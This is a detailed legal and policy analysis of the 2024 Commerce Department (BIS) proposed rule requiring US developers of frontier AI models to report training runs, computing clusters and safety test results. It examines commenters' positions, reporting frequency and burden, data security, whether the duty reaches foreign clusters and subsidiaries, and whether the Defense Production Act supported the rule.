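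SIIA's letter contains some clues to what BIS asked in its January 2024 survey, whose questions BIS never published. SIIA referred to a set of benchmarks "collected to assess general performance", recommended that BIS focus less on the concept of a "pause" in development, and wanted the questions to reflect the limited role of outside evaluators. SIIA's members had probably seen the survey, and if so, BIS had asked for much more than training plans and red-team results.

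BIS could check the answers only by noticing gaps in them, and several groups proposed other checks. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted BIS to interview developers' employees every quarter and let them report misleading answers anonymously. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result. It also suggested that developers name the hardware they had used and that BIS keep a register of large collections of chips within the United States. MIRI wanted cluster owners to identify their big customers, including those below the threshold, who might be splitting up a run. The last two proposals would have let BIS compare developers' answers with providers' records, which the cloud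 rule did not make possible for American customers.

### How often to report

BIS chose a quarterly schedule to get timely information about safety and security, and argued that fixed dates would help companies plan and make their work easier. It asked for comments on how often companies should report, and the commenters disagreed.

CCIA and SIIA wanted a report every six months or every year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one a year. CCIA added that BIS itself would struggle to review so much material every quarter. In the dated example, if the only report of the year had been due in January, BIS would have learned of the April decision in January 2026, two months after the run ended. With reports due in January and July, it would have learned on 15 July, seven weeks before the run started, but only because the July report happened to fall between the decision and the start.

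Safety groups broadly accepted the quarterly schedule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported it outright, and MIRI called it generally appropriate. But most of the groups worried about the time between notices. Encode Justice cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. The group argued that under the proposal, BIS might have learned of such an incident two and a half months later.

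Their remedies differed in what would set off an extra report:

- MIRI wanted prompt notice, for example within one business week, when a company decided on a reportable run that its last notice had not mentioned.
- Chaudhry wanted notice within a week of any unforeseen dangerous capability.
- Palisade Research wanted notice within five days of a major improvement in capability with imminent implications for national defence.
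- Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after the start of a large run, and in the two weeks before a model's release.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request reports between the quarterly dates.

MIRI's version is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has approved a run but could dispute what counts as a "major improvement". It also removes the incentive MIRI pointed out to start a risky run just after sending a notice. BIS might have learned more from this version combined with a twice-yearly schedule than from quarterly notices alone, with less routine work for the companies. Nobody on either side proposed quite this combination. MIRI considered anything less frequent than every six months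 insufficient, and it recommended tying the interval to the usual length of large training runs. If month-long runs became common, that recommendation would have required notices much more often than quarterly.

### How much work it would have been

BIS expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, the most BIS estimated, they would have averaged 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. With fewer companies, the average would have been higher, so 333 hours is the minimum average, although the Chamber called it the maximum for a company. BIS did not explain how it had arrived at the 5,000-hour total.

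All three trade associations considered the estimate too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA and the Chamber cited their members' experience, but none gave its own estimate. The Chamber wrote that a report would take time from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing and give legal advice.

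Even at ten times the estimate, each company would have needed only 3,330 hours a year, which is less than two full-time employees and a small expense for a business that can assemble tens of thousands of chips. The Center for AI Policy agreed with BIS that compliance would cost very little compared with training large models or running the clusters. I find this more convincing than the trade associations' complaint about hours, but their complaint about deadlines is stronger. A company cannot easily hire people to answer detailed questions about its red-team tests, so the testers would have to do it, perhaps in the weeks before a release. CCIA asked for 60 days to answer instead of 30, which BIS could have granted without sending notices less often.

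Letting companies confirm that a cluster was unchanged would have been an easier way to reduce their reporting work. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all asked whether a company would have to report the same cluster again every quarter. The wording of the reporting trigger suggests not, since "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster happens once. In its explanation of the rule, however, BIS expected companies to keep reporting for as long as they met the requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed. CCIA wanted companies to be able to affirm that a cluster was still in operation, which is nearly what BIS had described, but the draft regulation did not provide for it.

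SIIA also worried about start-ups, but BIS had already certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses, because only well-resourced technology companies could exceed the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that would have preferred thresholds based on a model's performance, objected that contributors to open-source models often work informally and across borders, and that it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. An informal group is unlikely to have the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, but a large company that publishes its weights could have them, and it would have no means of telling BIS who possessed copies.

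### Keeping the answers safe

A foreign intelligence service that obtained these answers would have learned where the most valuable model weights were and how their owners protected them. BIS recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. It promised to treat all of it as confidential under section 705, but under its draft, companies would have sent their notices to an ordinary email address.

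Commenters who agreed on little else objected to submitting reports by email. METR recommended end-to-end encryption using a key that BIS would publish, strict access controls and automated defences against phishing. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed out that if a company emails an encrypted attachment and then emails the password separately, an intruder who gets into the inbox obtains both. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated environment.

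The criticism was fair for the notices, which would have given the dates of planned runs. It was less fair for the detailed answers, because the draft let BIS decide how companies filed them, so BIS could have set up a secure portal without changing the rule.

The trade associations also asked BIS to confirm that the reports would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. Section 705 already restricted disclosure, so they were mostly asking for certainty. CCIA and SIIA went further and wanted BIS to collect as little information as possible, to limit what could be stolen from the government.

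That conflicted with how some of the safety groups wanted the information used. IAPS suggested that BIS might pass urgent safety information to other organisations. MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would cover training methods, the location of weights and cybersecurity details. The results of dangerous-capability tests would go to the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, but would not become public. The proposed rule did not specify which other agencies could see a company's answers.

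## Would the duty have followed a US developer to a foreign cluster?

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a US developer would very probably have had to report a large training run it carried out on a foreign cluster. The duty covered "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and the draft set no condition on where the machines were. But the developer could have avoided the duty by having a foreign subsidiary carry out the run. BIS never issued a final rule or guidance on either point, so both answers are interpretations of the draft, and a court might have disagreed.

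### Who was a covered U.S. person?

The draft in the Federal Register imposed the duty on four groups:

- US citizens;
- lawful permanent residents;
- entities organised under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches";
- "any person (individual) located in the United States".

The definition covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and it covers companies based on the law under which they were formed. Location matters only for other individuals, such as a French engineer working in California. The definition and both triggers apply regardless of where the machines are.

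The wording closely follows the standard definition of a US person in the Treasury Department's sanctions regulations, which bind the foreign offices of US companies. BIS probably borrowed it, so the phrase "foreign branches" already had an accepted meaning, which makes it stronger evidence that the duty applied abroad. Foreign branches do most of their work abroad, and if the duty had covered only training in the United States, the phrase would have mattered only for a branch that arranged training on machines there.

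BIS's reasons for the rule also concerned who developed a model, not where it was trained. It wanted defence manufacturers to have access to models "produced by U.S. companies", and a manufacturer can build such a model into a radar system whether the company trained it in Norway or Texas.

BIS narrowed the 2023 order's "companies" to covered U.S. persons but did not specify where their clusters had to be. The order required companies to report each cluster's location, but this is only weak evidence that it extended abroad, since officials would want to know the location of domestic clusters too. However, the White House did include a condition that a cluster be in a "single datacenter," and it could as easily have included one about countries.

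### Six arrangements

The Delaware company from the earlier examples again plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. This time the cluster has a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second and 400-gigabit links, so it exceeds both cluster thresholds. At 34% utilisation the run takes about 45 days. The table gives the most likely reading of the draft for this company and for two other employers of AI researchers.

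| Arrangement | Training trigger | Cluster trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The Delaware company rents a Norwegian operator's cluster | Applies | Doubtful, because renting may not be "coming into possession" |
| The Delaware company owns the cluster in Norway | Applies | Applies |
| The company's Norwegian branch carries out the run on a cluster it has bought | Applies, and the company reports | Applies, and the company reports |
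| The company's Norwegian subsidiary carries out the run on a cluster it has bought | Does not apply, unless the parent is really conducting the run | Does not apply |
| A French company trains in a US data centre | Probably does not apply | Does not apply to the French company, but a US owner of the cluster would report it |
| US citizens in Paris work on a French developer's run | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |

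### Renting or owning a cluster abroad

A developer that rents machines supplies the code and data, starts the run and decides when to stop it, while the operator keeps the chips running. The draft did not define "conducting", but in ordinary English the developer is conducting the run. It would be hard to argue that a Norwegian operator was conducting the Delaware company's training, so the training trigger applies.

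The cluster trigger is harder to interpret. It covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and the draft didn't define these terms either. A tenant possesses a flat that someone else owns, and a developer with sole use of a cluster for two years, whose own staff configure the machines, is in much the same position. "Coming into possession" ought to add something to "acquiring" and "developing", and renting is the most obvious candidate. A long lease also gives a company the hardware it needs to develop a model, which is what BIS wanted to know about.

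On the other hand, a cloud customer never holds the machines. The operator controls the building, replaces broken chips and can cut the customer off, so the customer is arguably buying a service. The law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* described the duty as falling on "developers and owners" of models and clusters, which leaves out a customer that only rents. But that was a one-line summary that did not discuss renting. "Coming into possession" could also be meant for narrower cases, such as a company that obtains a cluster through a merger or from a borrower who fails to repay a loan.

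Whether the duty would have applied probably depends on the terms of the rental. An exclusive lease of a whole cluster for a year or more looks like possession, while buying chip-hours from a shared pool doesn't. BIS could have settled this with a sentence in the final rule.

Whether renting counts as possession hardly matters for the run of 2 × 10^26 operations, because the company has to report the training anyway, but it does matter for a developer that does many smaller runs. At 34% utilisation, this cluster performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, sixteen times the training threshold. The company could divide them into eighteen runs of about 9 × 10^25 operations, none large enough to report. If renting isn't possession, BIS would have received no report of a year of training on one of the largest clusters in the world.

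If the Delaware company owns the Norwegian cluster, both triggers apply, even if the chips are in someone else's building. It is slightly unclear whether the rule covers clusters that a company owned before it took effect, because the trigger describes events that would already be over. BIS evidently meant to include them, since it wrote in its explanation that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information. It is less clear who the owner is, because a company that builds abroad may put the land, the power contract and the machines into a local company, which makes the owner a foreign subsidiary.

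### Branches and subsidiaries

A foreign branch has no legal existence apart from its company. If a Delaware company opens a branch in Oslo and the branch manager signs a lease, the company owes the rent. Likewise, if the branch carries out a training run, the company is carrying it out. The words "including foreign branches" therefore add little to the law, but they make clear that BIS had foreign offices in mind.

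A foreign subsidiary is a separate company. If the Delaware company instead forms a Norwegian company and holds all its shares, the Norwegian company signs the lease, employs the staff and owns what it buys. It is not organised under US law, so the definition doesn't cover it. Steptoe (2024) noted that the proposal didn't mention subsidiaries and took this to suggest that they had no duty to report. The omission was probably deliberate, because the Commerce Department had already considered the issue earlier that year, when it excluded foreign subsidiaries from the cloud rule after commenters asked it to.

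A company couldn't escape the duty just by changing the name on the lease. If engineers in San Francisco write the training code, start the run and monitor it, and the Norwegian subsidiary only pays for the machines, the Delaware parent is still conducting the run and would have to report it. If the subsidiary's own researchers plan and carry out the run in Oslo, the parent isn't conducting the run and BIS receives no notice. Many real arrangements would fall between these two. For example, the parent might approve the budget and supply the code, with staff in both countries sharing the work. The draft contained no test for such cases.

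The gap is therefore narrower than it looks. Forming a Norwegian company is easy, but a US developer would also have to move the people who run its training, and those people may not want to go. A developer that already had a strong research team abroad could have used the gap with almost no difficulty.

BIS could have closed this gap by adding entities that a covered U.S. person "owns or controls" to the definition. Even without that change, BIS could have asked a parent about its subsidiaries once the parent had sent a notice for some other reason. When it adopted its general rules for industrial surveys in the Federal Register (2015), BIS wrote that it may request information about "a corporation as a whole" or about particular units. But a parent whose subsidiaries did all the large training would never have sent the first notice. BIS would have had to suspect something and send an ordinary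 survey, like the one it sent in January 2024.

### A French company in Virginia

In the reverse case, the draft probably did not require a French developer training in Virginia to report, which is odd because the government's authority is strongest on US territory. The company is not organised under US law, and the draft's words about location cover only a "person (individual)".

The law firms disagreed on this point. Steptoe listed "entities located within the United States" among those who had to report, whereas Baker Botts mentioned only individuals. Steptoe's version makes better policy, but Baker Botts's matches the text. The corresponding part of the cloud rule's definition does not contain the word "individual", so BIS seems to have added it. Perhaps the drafters assumed that a foreign company operating on this scale in the United States would do so through a US subsidiary, which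 the definition covers. By contrast, Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the 2023 order applied to any entity that acquired a large cluster.

The question of who conducts the run also arises when a foreign developer trains on a US cluster. If researchers in Paris control the training remotely and the Virginia subsidiary only owns the machines, the subsidiary has to report the cluster but perhaps not the run. If the French company rents from a US cloud company, the owner of the cluster reports having acquired it, but not who uses it. The cloud rule would have closed much of that gap, because the customer is foreign. The two proposals fit together better here than they did for American developers abroad.

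### American employees of a foreign developer

The definition includes US citizens in every country, and Inside Government Contracts pointed out that it included natural persons as well as legal entities. An American engineer who works in Paris for the French developer is therefore a covered U.S. person. Whether the engineer has to report also depends on the meaning of "conducting".

If the company conducts a training run, rather than its employees, an American engineer working for a foreign developer has no duty to report it. BIS seems to have assumed the same, since its estimate of at most 15 respondents counted only companies. If every American on a foreign developer's staff had to report, the estimate should have included them.

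The alternative has strange results. Each engineer would have had to email BIS about the employer's secret plans every quarter, then answer detailed questions about model weights that the engineer might never have seen. The survey rules do not accept a private non-disclosure agreement as a reason for failing to respond, so an employment contract would not have excused the engineer. Engineers at French companies might also have broken a 1968 French statute that forbids them to give foreign authorities certain sensitive business information.

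BIS has written rules for American employees of foreign companies before. In October 2022 it required US persons to obtain a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, and it specified the kinds of support, such as shipping or servicing equipment. Its 2024 draft reporting rule did not mention support.

An American who founded and runs a foreign developer probably doesn't have to report either, though this case is less clear. A founder who personally decides on the run, chooses the data and orders the training to begin could be said to conduct it, but the company would normally own the machines and the weights. The part of the definition that covers individuals would apply most naturally to a person who trains a model on their own account, and few people can pay for 10^26 operations.

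### The presumption that statutes stop at the border

BIS could not require more than the Defense Production Act allowed, and the Act contains no statement that its reporting powers apply abroad. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. They reason that Congress usually legislates about domestic matters, and that judges should not cause conflicts with other countries by accident.

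In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange sued in New York, alleging fraud over the value of the bank's mortgage business in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the securities statute they relied on focused on purchases and sales in the United States, even though some of the alleged deception took place in Florida.

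*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test for cases involving conduct abroad. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct Congress wanted to regulate or the interest it wanted to protect. If the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, the statute applies, even if other conduct took place elsewhere.

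BIS would probably have failed at the first step. Section 705, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person". The Act's definition of "person", in the Code's *Definitions*, covers individuals, corporations and other groups without reference to nationality. But the Supreme Court has held that general words such as "any" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality, because almost every statute contains them.

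A US statute also does not apply abroad just because the company is American. In a 1991 case about the Arabian American Oil Company, a US citizen who worked in Saudi Arabia for a Delaware company sued it for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the employment statute did not protect him there. Congress changed the law that year to cover Americans who work abroad for US companies or for foreign companies that US companies control. Anyone defending the BIS proposal would have to explain why the law should treat a Delaware company in Norway differently from one in Saudi Arabia.

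### Is a report about Norway a foreign act?

The best explanation is that the proposal required reports but did not restrict training. The Delaware company could have trained any model in Norway, with or without safety measures. Its duty was to email a US agency and answer questions, which it would normally do from its headquarters. If the focus of section 705 is the supply of information to the government, the relevant conduct is domestic. Discrimination law, by contrast, governed how the oil company treated its employee in Saudi Arabia.

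*WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018) provides some support for the view that the duty would have followed the developer abroad. A US company shipped components overseas, where its customers assembled them into a patented system, and the patent's owner lost foreign contracts as a result. The Supreme Court allowed the owner to recover the lost foreign profits because the statute focused on exporting the components from the United States. A court could similarly treat a foreign training run as a foreign fact relevant to a domestic reporting duty.

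A company challenging the rule would reply that the duty exists only because of the training run in Norway. It would argue that if reporting requirements always counted as domestic, an agency could extend nearly any statute abroad by requiring reports. It might add that the statutes requiring Americans to report foreign bank accounts mention those accounts explicitly, while section 705 has no comparable language.

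The reply has force against an agency that uses reports to enforce a rule about conduct. It is weaker against section 705, because Congress wrote that section as a power to gather information. A court would therefore probably have upheld the duty for a US company that manages its training from the United States. No court got to decide, because BIS never finished the rule.

The argument is weaker the further the person who must report is from the United States. An American living in Paris who fails to email BIS arguably fails to do so in Paris. Congress can impose duties on such people. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in France who had ignored subpoenas to testify in Washington. But the statute in that case was about citizens abroad, and section 705 is not. The argument has almost no force for a French company in France.

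### What counts as the US industrial base?

BIS relied on a sentence in section 705 that lets the government collect information to assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". A training run in Norway might not seem to be part of that base.

The Act's definitions give this objection some support. They define the "domestic industrial base" as the domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, what national defence requires. A "domestic source" is a business that does substantially all of its research, engineering and production for certain government contracts in the United States or Canada. Any other business is a "foreign source". A developer that trained a model for the Pentagon in Norway could lose its status as a domestic source for that contract, even if it were a Delaware company.

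However, section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", not the defined term. Congress added the sentence containing that phrase in 2003, in the same law that revised the Act's definitions, when the defined term was "domestic defense industrial base". The difference could be careless, but it gives BIS room to argue that the wider phrase includes the capabilities of US companies wherever they are. The definition of a domestic source also concerns work under a contract with the government, and most frontier training is commercial.

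Even on the narrow meaning, an official can't assess domestic capacity without knowing how much work US companies do elsewhere. Suppose five US developers report runs above the threshold and four of them train in Norway. The government would need to know that before assuming it could rely on their clusters in a war. It also has to know where a company works to decide whether the company is a domestic source at all. A rule that excluded foreign runs would leave officials with a misleading picture of American industry.

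The opening findings of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as later amended, repeatedly refer to the domestic industrial base and domestic productive capacity, but they also call for responses to "actions taken outside of the United States" that could reduce supplies of strategic and critical materials. Congress was thus thinking about foreign events, but mainly about the shortages they could cause, and it would be a stretch to read this passage as permission to collect reports on foreign computing clusters.

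Congress has named the foreign countries where work counts as domestic under the Defense Production Act. The Act's general definition of a domestic source includes Canada. In December 2023 Congress added Australia and the United Kingdom, but only for the part of the Act that finances production. Norway's absence from both lists matters to whether a Norwegian data centre belongs to the domestic industrial base, but much less to what a Delaware company must tell the US government.

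### What BIS had asked before

BIS and its predecessors had run industrial surveys since the mid-1980s, so their practice gives some indication of how they understood section 705. The 2015 survey rules list "Facility Locations" among the usual topics but do not specify whether a company must include foreign plants. BIS designs each questionnaire for the industry it is studying, so only the individual forms could show how often it has asked about foreign plants.

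The section 705 survey on older Chinese chips is a closer match than the general list because it required companies to report on foreign production. But asking a company about its suppliers is a smaller step than asking about its own factory abroad, and the survey focused on US supply chains.

BIS may exempt a recipient that "has no physical presence in the United States of any kind". Only a recipient that would otherwise have to answer needs an exemption, so BIS evidently thought that section 705 could apply to companies with no US office. BIS also maintained that its rules demanded nothing beyond what the statute already required, a broad claim that a court would not have to accept. Because the exemption was at its own discretion, BIS never had to defend that claim against an unwilling foreign company. In June 2026, the definition of "person" in *Definitions*, part of the survey rules in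 the government's online eCFR, still had no territorial limit.

Congress has authorised questions about foreign business more directly in other reporting programmes. For example, BIS collects reports on "offset" agreements, in which a US arms manufacturer promises a foreign buyer something extra, such as production work in the buyer's country. The eCFR lists this programme next to the survey rules, but companies report these activities abroad under a separate provision of the Defense Production Act that Congress wrote for offsets.

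The Commerce Department also surveys international investment and trade in services. The rules in the eCFR's *Survey of International Trade in Services Between U.S. and Foreign Persons* (2012) rest on a statute dedicated to those subjects, under which US parents must report on their foreign affiliates. A lawyer challenging the AI proposal would cite both programmes as proof that Congress says so when it wants companies to report on foreign operations. BIS could answer that they show such reporting is ordinary for American companies.

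### Records held abroad

Section 705 doesn't let the Delaware company refuse to provide its training logs and security plans, even if it keeps them in Oslo. A person need not bring records away from the place where they usually keep them if they supply a sworn copy or agree with the government on what the records contain. The provision is meant for convenience, and distance hardly matters for digital records.

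Courts have generally asked whether a company controls its records, wherever they are stored. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a contempt order against First National City Bank, which had refused to produce records from its branch in Frankfurt. The bank argued that it could face lawsuits in Germany for breaking bank secrecy, but the court found the risk too slight to excuse it. Courts often apply the same approach to a wholly owned subsidiary's records, because a parent can usually order the subsidiary to hand them over. BIS could therefore have asked the Delaware company for its Norwegian subsidiary's records, even though the subsidiary had no duty to report under the draft.

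In the main decision on the other side, the same appeals court held in 2016 that a warrant did not oblige Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The case involved a customer's private messages and a statute that the court thought was mainly meant to protect privacy, so a developer reporting on its own training run has weaker grounds to object.

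Section 705 also authorises the government to inspect "premises or property", but the proposed rule did not use that power. BIS officials could not have inspected a Norwegian data centre without Norway's consent, whoever owned the machines. They could have asked the Delaware company to describe the building's security, but they would have had to rely on its answer.

A company that rents a cluster may not know who can enter the building or how staff handle the machines, because the Norwegian operator decides both. BIS would have struggled to make the operator respond. US courts can enforce a section 705 subpoena only against someone who is "found", lives or does business in their district. In 1980, a federal appeals court in Washington also refused to let a US agency serve a subpoena by post on the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain in France. The Delaware company could have asked for a right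 to the information in its lease, but the operator could have refused.

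## Was the Defense Production Act a sound legal basis?

The Defense Production Act probably allowed BIS to require reports, at least on training plans, clusters and security measures, because section 705 gives the president very wide power to collect information from industry. The Act gave BIS less support for making the reports permanent and for leaving itself free to ask about almost anything. If the Act had not allowed BIS to require reports at all, it would not have mattered whether the reporting duty covered training runs abroad.

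### What the Act allows

The Act of 1950 had seven titles, and three still operate. They appear as separate subchapters in the U.S. Code (2023):

- Title I lets the president make companies accept certain orders and fill them ahead of others. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors and other companies produce ventilators.
- Title III lets the government pay for extra production capacity, for example through loans to private companies.
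- Title VII contains general provisions, including the Act's definitions, its rules on enforcement and section 705.

Under section 705 the president may obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make people keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Act. When Congress wrote the section in 1950, the Act also covered wage and price controls, which officials could hardly have enforced without looking at companies' books. Congress added the sentence about studies of the industrial base, on which BIS relied, only in 2003.

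The U.S. Code also limits how the government may use the power. The president must issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. The regulations must also ensure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of their testimony. The power lasts for two years after the Act lapses.

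Wilfully failing to report is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992. The general federal statute on fines probably raises it to $200,000 for an organisation, but even that is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The maximum penalties under the cloud rule were much heavier.

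Section 705 contains no civil fine. If a company carelessly failed to report, the government's main remedy would have been a court order under section 706, which lets judges grant injunctions without requiring the government to post a bond. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt, and a judge can increase the fines until it obeys. A large developer would have had much more reason to fear these escalating fines than the $10,000 criminal fine.

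The secrecy provision, section 705(d), protects information that the president considers confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. An official who wilfully discloses it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to report. BIS could probably still have passed a developer's answers to other agencies, such as the Pentagon, because the provision does not expressly bar sharing between agencies. For decades section 705 also contained a stricter paragraph about the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. That paragraph barred disclosure to the public "or to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions, until Congress removed it in 1992.

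### How the power reached BIS

Section 705 gives its powers to the president. President Obama delegated them to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, and the department delegated them to BIS. The 2015 survey rules, in part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, govern how BIS uses them.

BIS therefore had the power to survey AI developers before Biden signed the 2023 order. That order directed the Commerce Department to use the power for a particular purpose, and BIS cited both orders as authority in the Federal Register notice for its 2024 proposed rule. But a president cannot delegate more power than Congress has given him, so the 2023 order couldn't have authorized the rule if section 705 was too narrow to support it.

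### What BIS had used it for

BIS normally uses section 705 to study one industry at a time. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, says these studies run for a limited time and end in a long written assessment. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that generally favours government oversight of advanced AI. He notes that the bureau had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

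Even these studies were once controversial. After signing a bill that renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime, saying this would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who owned and worked in American businesses. The 2003 amendment largely settled that objection, because Congress knew that the Commerce Department was conducting industry studies and wrote into the Act that the president could have them done.

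BIS's whole survey programme was expected to take 28,000 respondents 308,000 hours a year, or 11 hours each, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice. BIS's estimate for the AI reports came to at least 333 hours for each company, about 30 times as much. BIS nevertheless planned to collect them under its existing approval for ordinary surveys. That approval concerns federal paperwork and doesn't settle what section 705 allows, but a challenger would have used the difference in hours to argue that this was no ordinary survey.

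### The case for the rule

The best argument for BIS is the text of the statute. Section 705 does not limit how often the government may ask for information, and the power to make people keep records implies a continuing duty. The section also lets the president act "by regulation", so BIS's decision to write a rule instead of sending a questionnaire was not suspicious. Bullock argues that nothing in the Act prevents a continuous survey.

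The Act also defines "national defense" broadly, including homeland security, energy production, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 1950 the term covered only military and atomic energy operations. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, traces how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure can be "cyber-based", which matters because BIS wanted to learn about automated hacking, among other dangers.

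Besides these wider meanings, BIS relied on the argument that defence suppliers would need the models to remain competitive. That argument had support in the Act, because Congress had connected competitiveness with defence in an opening finding. If the government decided to encourage more development, Title III would allow it to fund that work. A study that helps officials decide whether to use another part of the Act is close to the core of section 705.

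Some experts had expected the section to support such reports. James Baker, a former federal judge, wrote in a 2021 paper that it was "clearly written" and gave strong authority, though he predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government used it on private AI companies. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock et al. (2024) reviewed many statutes, from export controls to copyright law, and placed the Defense Production Act among the most promising sources of power over frontier AI.

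### Is it only for emergencies?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal as an abuse of a Korean War statute. It argued that the Act is for emergencies, and that at other times the government should not use it for purposes not directly linked to defence production.

Mehra also opposes Biden's use of the Act, but she undermines this objection by quoting a passage under which the Act is meant to make critical goods available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Presidents of both parties have also used it for purposes that had little to do with weapons. Bullock's examples include supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

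Past practice is weaker evidence than the text, since a president may have exceeded the Act without anyone suing. Mehra thinks this has happened more than once, for example when Biden used the Act in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". To the extent that Congress wrote the expansions itself, his complaint is a reason to amend the Act but does not show that BIS broke it.

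### Does it cover only production?

Republican officials made a narrower argument against the 2023 order. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Raimondo that the president could order the production of materials for military defence but could not supervise the development of a new technology. According to the Utah Attorney General, they also objected to giving the federal government a "gatekeeping function" through mandatory testing and reporting. Bullock wrote that several prominent Republican politicians also called the reporting duty unlawful. In March 2024, a House subcommittee chaired by Representative Nancy Mace held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

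The attorneys general were right that Titles I and III concern production. But section 705 is a separate power to collect information, and the government has used it for decades to ask companies about matters other than government orders. The attorneys general also overstated the reporting duty, which did not require companies to run tests or get approval and so would not have let the government block a model.

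Mehra's brief makes the argument in the most detail. She wrote it as a Yale law student for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She concedes that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the president significant discretion. But she argues that this discretion extends only to enforcing and administering the Act, which exists to secure the supply of critical goods. She also argues that AI is not in short supply, and that the order sought "abstract knowledge", whereas past presidents had used the Act for tangible needs.

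Most of this does not fit section 705 well. Any power to collect information yields knowledge, and an official often can't tell whether something is in short supply without asking who makes it. Mehra also relies on the order's passages on fraud, algorithmic bias and labelling AI-generated content, but these come from its opening statements of purpose and principle, which covered the whole order. Section 4.2(a) had its own purpose, which included national defence, and BIS had given a defence reason for each kind of information it wanted by the time Mehra wrote.

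One of her proposals for a lawful order resembles the BIS rule. She thinks courts would probably defer to President Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, to guard against foreign adversaries. For much the same reason, BIS wanted to ask how developers protected their training and weights. She would also let the president require developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is far more intrusive than requiring a report.

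### When does a study become regulation?

Opponents had a better argument about the scheme's purpose and form. An industrial study measures an industry and then ends, but the AI reports had no end date and no one had to produce an assessment from them. The White House and BIS had also presented the reports to the public largely as a safety measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also intended to use AI developers' answers differently from those in its survey of drug ingredients. Its page for that survey assures companies that their individual answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding. BIS planned to use the AI answers to judge which models were fit for defence products, so a poor answer could have lost a developer business, which makes the scheme look more like an inspection.

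In BIS's favour, it would have regulated only the reporting, and AI changes fast enough to justify repeated studies. A court would probably have accepted this argument for training plans and clusters, which are ordinary subjects for a study of industrial capacity. It might have been more sceptical about tests for self-replication, though the Act's definition of national defense includes "homeland security", which would have helped BIS.

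The requirement to define the scope of an inquiry in advance is a harder problem. The draft listed four subjects and then allowed questions that "may not be limited to" them. Bullock counted this flexibility among the rule's strengths, but a court could have questioned whether anyone had defined the scope when the questions could cover anything. BIS could have fixed this by publishing a defined list of questions, or by recording the scope and purpose of each set before sending it. OpenAI's comment on the proposal similarly asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it for a single stated purpose.

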